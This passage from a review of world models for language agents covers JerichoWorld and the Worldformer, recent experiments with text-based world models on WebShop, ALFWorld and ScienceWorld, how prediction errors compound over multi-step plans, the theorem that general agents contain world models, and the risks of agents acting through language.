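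This is easier than the JerichoWorld task in one important way, because the system doesn't have to come up with the action. A user can also see the reason for a prediction. If the system rejects "drain the pasta", it shows which condition it predicted was unmet, whereas the Worldformer doesn't explain why a command is missing from its list. Xie and colleagues chose cooking because its steps depend heavily on one another, which they considered less true of actions in the fictional worlds that Ammanabrolu and Riedl had used.

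Recent work on Jericho has also moved to other prediction targets. Wang and colleagues evaluate their 2026 models on predicting the game's text output up to 20 moves ahead, given the intervening actions, rather than on listing the commands that would work.

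## Why world models might matter for language agents

Ammanabrolu and Riedl tested how well the Worldformer predicts, but neither 2021 paper has an agent use it to play a game. They justify building such a model with an argument about what agents need, and later research has tested parts of that argument.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl start from a hypothesis in earlier work, mostly on visual games, that an agent can plan better if it can predict how its actions will change the world. In those studies, agents practised partly or wholly inside a learned simulation and so needed fewer moves in the real game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl expected the same benefit in text games, where they call learning by trial and error alone "extremely data inefficient". They wanted one model to predict both which actions are open to an agent and what each would change.

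In *Interactive and Grounded Language Learning*, a talk at Stanford, Ammanabrolu (2024) compared world models with human feedback. Feedback shapes "how" an agent carries out a task, while the agent uses a world model to determine "what" action to take in the current context and "why", given how the environment works. JerichoWorld's two prediction tasks cover only part of this. An agent can use a list of valid actions to see which ones would change something, but it still needs a goal or a reward to choose between them. For example, dropping a lantern down a well can be as valid as lighting it.

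Ammanabrolu's PEARLS Lab at UC San Diego has a project on using large language models as world models. On its undated project page, which lists papers up to 2023, the lab writes that these models "still struggle to be effective world models" for embodied agents. The lab also sees great potential in them, because people form world models by reading.

The argument for world models like the Worldformer depends on four premises:

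1. An agent that foresees consequences chooses better and needs fewer real trials.
2. More accurate graphs and action lists make better players.
3. An agent can chain one-step predictions into longer plans.
4. An explicit graph is a better record of the state than free text.

### Foresight and the cost of a trial

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the value of foresight in a study published the next year as *From Word to World* (2026). One of their environments was WebShop, a simulated online shop where a purchase ends the task and can't be undone. Before buying, the agent asked a world model whether the purchase would succeed. If the model predicted failure, the agent went on shopping. These are the success rates, in percent, for four of the seven agents:

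| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven agents improved, but the best ones gained only a few points. Judging from the percentages, each agent seems to have attempted between 100 and 200 tasks, so gains that small could be due to chance. The agents used for comparison also made no checks, so some of the improvement may have come from making the agents shop for longer, however good the predictions were.

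World models can also save real trials by generating playthroughs for agents to train on. Li and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 successful playthroughs, taken either from the real environment or from the world model. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments that Ammanabrolu helped create, the two sets worked about equally well. But the world model had learned from some 40,000 real playthroughs, so the method saves trials only if people reuse the model for many agents or tasks.

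Those savings matter more when each trial takes more resources. Yang (2026) argues in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that trial and error has already produced superhuman agents in games, mathematics and coding, where trials take few resources. She sees the need for world models in robotics, machine-learning engineering and scientific experiments. By this reasoning, Jericho's games are a good place to test world models but don't illustrate the need for them well, since trials there take few resources and can be undone.

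An agent also has to be able to use a world model's predictions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites Qian and colleagues, who found that current agents fail to use world models as planning tools. The agents lacked a way to decide when to run a simulation and how to act on the results.

### From better predictions to better players

Ammanabrolu and Riedl cite two earlier systems as evidence of a link between prediction and play. Q*BERT played better when its graphs were more accurate, and better action suggestions from CALM also improved play. Each system handled only one of the two tasks, and neither used the Worldformer. The results of Shi and colleagues fit that link less well, because their agent with a tuned version of CALM outscored an agent given the true list of valid actions, mostly because of one game.

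A more accurate prediction can be less useful to an agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, gives an example from WebShop. A predicted page can match the real one almost word for word but leave out the product the agent is looking for. A looser prediction that includes the product would lead the agent to the right action. Huang and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, therefore rewarded a world model for predictions that left an agent's next choice unchanged. The model's one-step accuracy stayed the same, but its simulated tasks matched the real ones much better. JerichoWorld's scores also don't account for how useful a prediction is, since they give a triple about the scenery as much weight as one about the key to the exit.

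Zuo and colleagues provide a more direct test. Their model, Qwen-AgentWorld, learned from more than 10 million records of interaction with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, websites and phones. Given an action, it writes out what the environment would return. They trained copies of one agent on simulated office and coding tasks, using either Qwen-AgentWorld or a general-purpose model, Qwen3.6-Plus, as the simulator:

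| Simulator | Prediction score | Agent on Claw-Eval | Agent on QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | – | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.8 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 58.7 | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Another language model scores each prediction out of 100 by comparing it with the real output. Here, the model that predicted more accurately was clearly the better one for training agents.

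In a second experiment, on tasks that involve many software tools, accuracy wasn't enough. Training in an ordinary Qwen-AgentWorld simulation lowered the agent's success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. The rate rose to 36.1 percent when the researchers also instructed the simulator when to inject errors or withhold part of a result. They concluded that without such instructions the simulator had too little information about the situation to respond faithfully.

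### How errors accumulate

To plan several moves ahead, an agent has to feed each prediction into the next. If each prediction is right with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of k correct predictions in a row is p^k. A model with 99 percent accuracy would get through 50 steps without an error about 61 percent of the time, and one with 95 percent accuracy about 8 percent of the time.

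Real errors aren't independent. A model that wrongly predicts that a chest is open may make further mistakes about its contents. But some errors don't affect the plan, and when errors cluster in a few difficult games, more of the other games have none.

In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as a world model on 40,000 to 70,000 GPT-4o playthroughs per environment, then tested it on single steps and longer runs. In the one-step test, the model had to predict the environment's next text exactly, along with whether the task had succeeded. In the longer test, seven agents carried out tasks inside the world model, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment.

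| Environment | Exact next-step predictions (%) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.87 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.60 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (computer-generated text games) | 70.60 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.05 | 0.67 |

The simple formula can be misleading, as it is for TextWorld. It implies that with 70.6 percent accuracy per step, only 3 percent of ten-step runs would be free of errors, yet plans made inside the model worked almost as well as plans made in the real games. One reason is that exact matching counts a correct description in different words as an error. The model did worse on WebShop because search results there are hard to predict. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

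The ratio can also make a world model look better than it is, because it compares only success rates. GPT-4o-mini has a perfect ratio of 1.00 in ALFWorld, even though it succeeded at only 7.69 percent of tasks in either setting. In TextWorld, the same agent won every game inside the world model, but only 69 percent of the replays succeeded.

These results partly address the PEARLS Lab's complaint about language models. Without extra training, the best model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 77 percent one-step accuracy on ALFWorld after seeing three examples. Training on the environment brought a much smaller model close to 100 percent, and it remained accurate in unfamiliar types of room. But for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the world model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things hidden from the agent, so it didn't have to guess what was in a closed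 drawer. Ammanabrolu and Riedl hoped their model would make this kind of guess, such as what was in a locked chest.

The training data also has to cover the mistakes agents make. In ScienceWorld, a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o playthroughs had a consistency ratio of only 0.49 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Using the same number of playthroughs from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. JerichoWorld may have the same problem, because its examples stay close to winning walkthroughs.

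Predictions stay useful for fewer steps in less predictable settings. The 2026 survey describes a system that consults tutorials while predicting the results of actions on a desktop computer, and its predictions remained useful for up to three steps. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agent vs. Parametric World Models*, warn that an agent that imagines state changes as it plans can record a false claim about the state as fact. The Worldformer, which missed most of the triples it had to predict, would probably lose track of a game within a few moves.

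### Graphs, text and code

Ammanabrolu and Riedl call knowledge graphs "superior state representations" compared with a game's text alone, citing earlier agents that used graphs to remember places and narrow down their actions. Most of the recent models produce text instead of graphs. Li and colleagues (2025) chose free text because structured formats usually have to be designed for one environment, while the same text model can describe a kitchen or a shop.

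Their survey describes the trade-offs between ways of representing an environment. Language models can easily read and write free text, but it does little to keep a description complete or consistent. A graph or table makes individual facts easier to track and check. Executable code gives the same result every time, but someone has to produce a program for each environment, and many environments don't follow rules that a program can capture.

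The survey also compares predicting the whole next state with predicting only what changes. It recommends predicting whole states for text games, where descriptions are short, and changes for web pages, where one click may alter a few items among thousands of words. The Worldformer, however, did about ten points better on text games when it predicted only the graph difference. This may be because a modern language model can reliably copy an unchanged passage, whereas the Worldformer had to generate names with a decoder that had no pretraining.

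DynaWeb, a 2026 system for web agents, comes closest to the Worldformer's method. It predicts a description of how the page will change, then applies it to the old page to produce the new one. According to the survey, descriptions of changes work well for short plans, but in one comparison of output formats their performance fell fastest as plans became longer.

A world model that outputs text can also use an explicit record of the state. To train search agents, Zuo and colleagues built 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts. Qwen-AgentWorld then wrote search results consistent with those facts. After this training, an agent's score on real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. The database recorded the state of each world, much as a knowledge graph would, but the experiment doesn't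 show how much of the gain came from the database.

Unlike Kim and colleagues' follow-up, the recent work resembles the 2021 papers more than it builds on them. Neither Li and colleagues' 2025 study nor the Qwen-AgentWorld report cites either paper, and the survey's chart of representative systems doesn't include the Worldformer. The 2025 study is linked to them indirectly, through its use of ScienceWorld and its citation of Riedl's later work on preconditions and effects.

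### Agents without a separate world model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. On this view, an agent can act, look at the result and act again, without an internal model to predict what will happen. Many capable agents have since learned without explicit training in prediction.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that such agents must nevertheless have learned one if they are good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals. The proof recovers the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a gate, which then closes again. The agent can aim for either of two results from 100 pulls: the gate opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. Its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent will tend to pick the likelier result, so repeating the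 question with different thresholds reveals roughly how often the lever works. Applied to every state and action, the method yields a world model whose errors satisfy:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, and P̂ is the estimate. The agent can handle up to n subgoals in sequence, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, P̂ is within 0.075 of P. If an action always has the same result, as most do in text games, P is 0 or 1 and the error is zero.

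The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Text games break the last two conditions. A closed chest hides its contents, and a player who has eaten a sandwich can't get it back, unless restarting the game counts as a move. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden worlds and to agents that choose at random, but still assumes that every state is reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a world model.

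The theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn how its world works anyway. But the theorem is also compatible with training only the agent and letting a world model form inside it.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, combine the two approaches. While one language model learns to choose actions by reinforcement learning, it also learns to predict the text that followed some of those actions:

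L = L_RL + λL_WM, where λ = max(0, 1 − R/R_max)

L_RL is the loss for choosing actions and L_WM is the loss for predicting what follows. R is the average reward on a task and R_max is the highest possible reward, so prediction counts for less as the agent improves. After training, the agent chooses actions without running a simulation. With a small model and a standard learning method, success rose from 70.0 to 77.9 percent on ALFWorld and from 60.6 to 68.6 percent on WebShop. With a larger model and a stronger method, the gains shrank to 1.0 and 2.9 points. The Worldformer was also trained on two tasks that shared a network, but it learned to list valid actions, not to choose among them.

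Zuo and colleagues trained a model only to predict what environments would return, then tested it as an agent. Its success rate rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on command-line tasks and from 64.5 to 67.9 percent on a set of software repairs. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list on a server that rejected its messages. Before the training, it wrongly predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough and ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would check the recipient's address first and fixed the list of accepted addresses. The baseline was the same model before the training, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice at reasoning in general.

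Together, these experiments support teaching agents how their environments work more strongly than they support giving agents a separate model to consult at every move.

### Risks of acting through language

Ammanabrolu and Riedl discussed the risks of their work at the end of the Worldformer paper. They saw no direct application to robotics and expected text world models to be most useful where language itself causes change, which would reduce physical risks. Cognitive and emotional risks would remain, because any system that generates language can produce biased or offensive text, by accident or by design. The games themselves include violence, such as running a troll through with a sword. They relied on manual checks and players' reviews to keep out extreme material. They noted that people might apply this kind of learning to tasks no one could anticipate.

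This division between physical and emotional harm leaves out much of what language agents now do. In the environments that Qwen-AgentWorld simulates, a line of text can delete a file or place an order. World models could make such agents more capable and help prevent mistakes, as in the WebShop experiment, where agents checked a purchase before making it. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could also improve safety by extracting a world model from a capable agent and using it to examine the agent's plans. Such checks depend on the world model's accuracy, and Li and colleagues' model had its lowest consistency ratio in WebShop.
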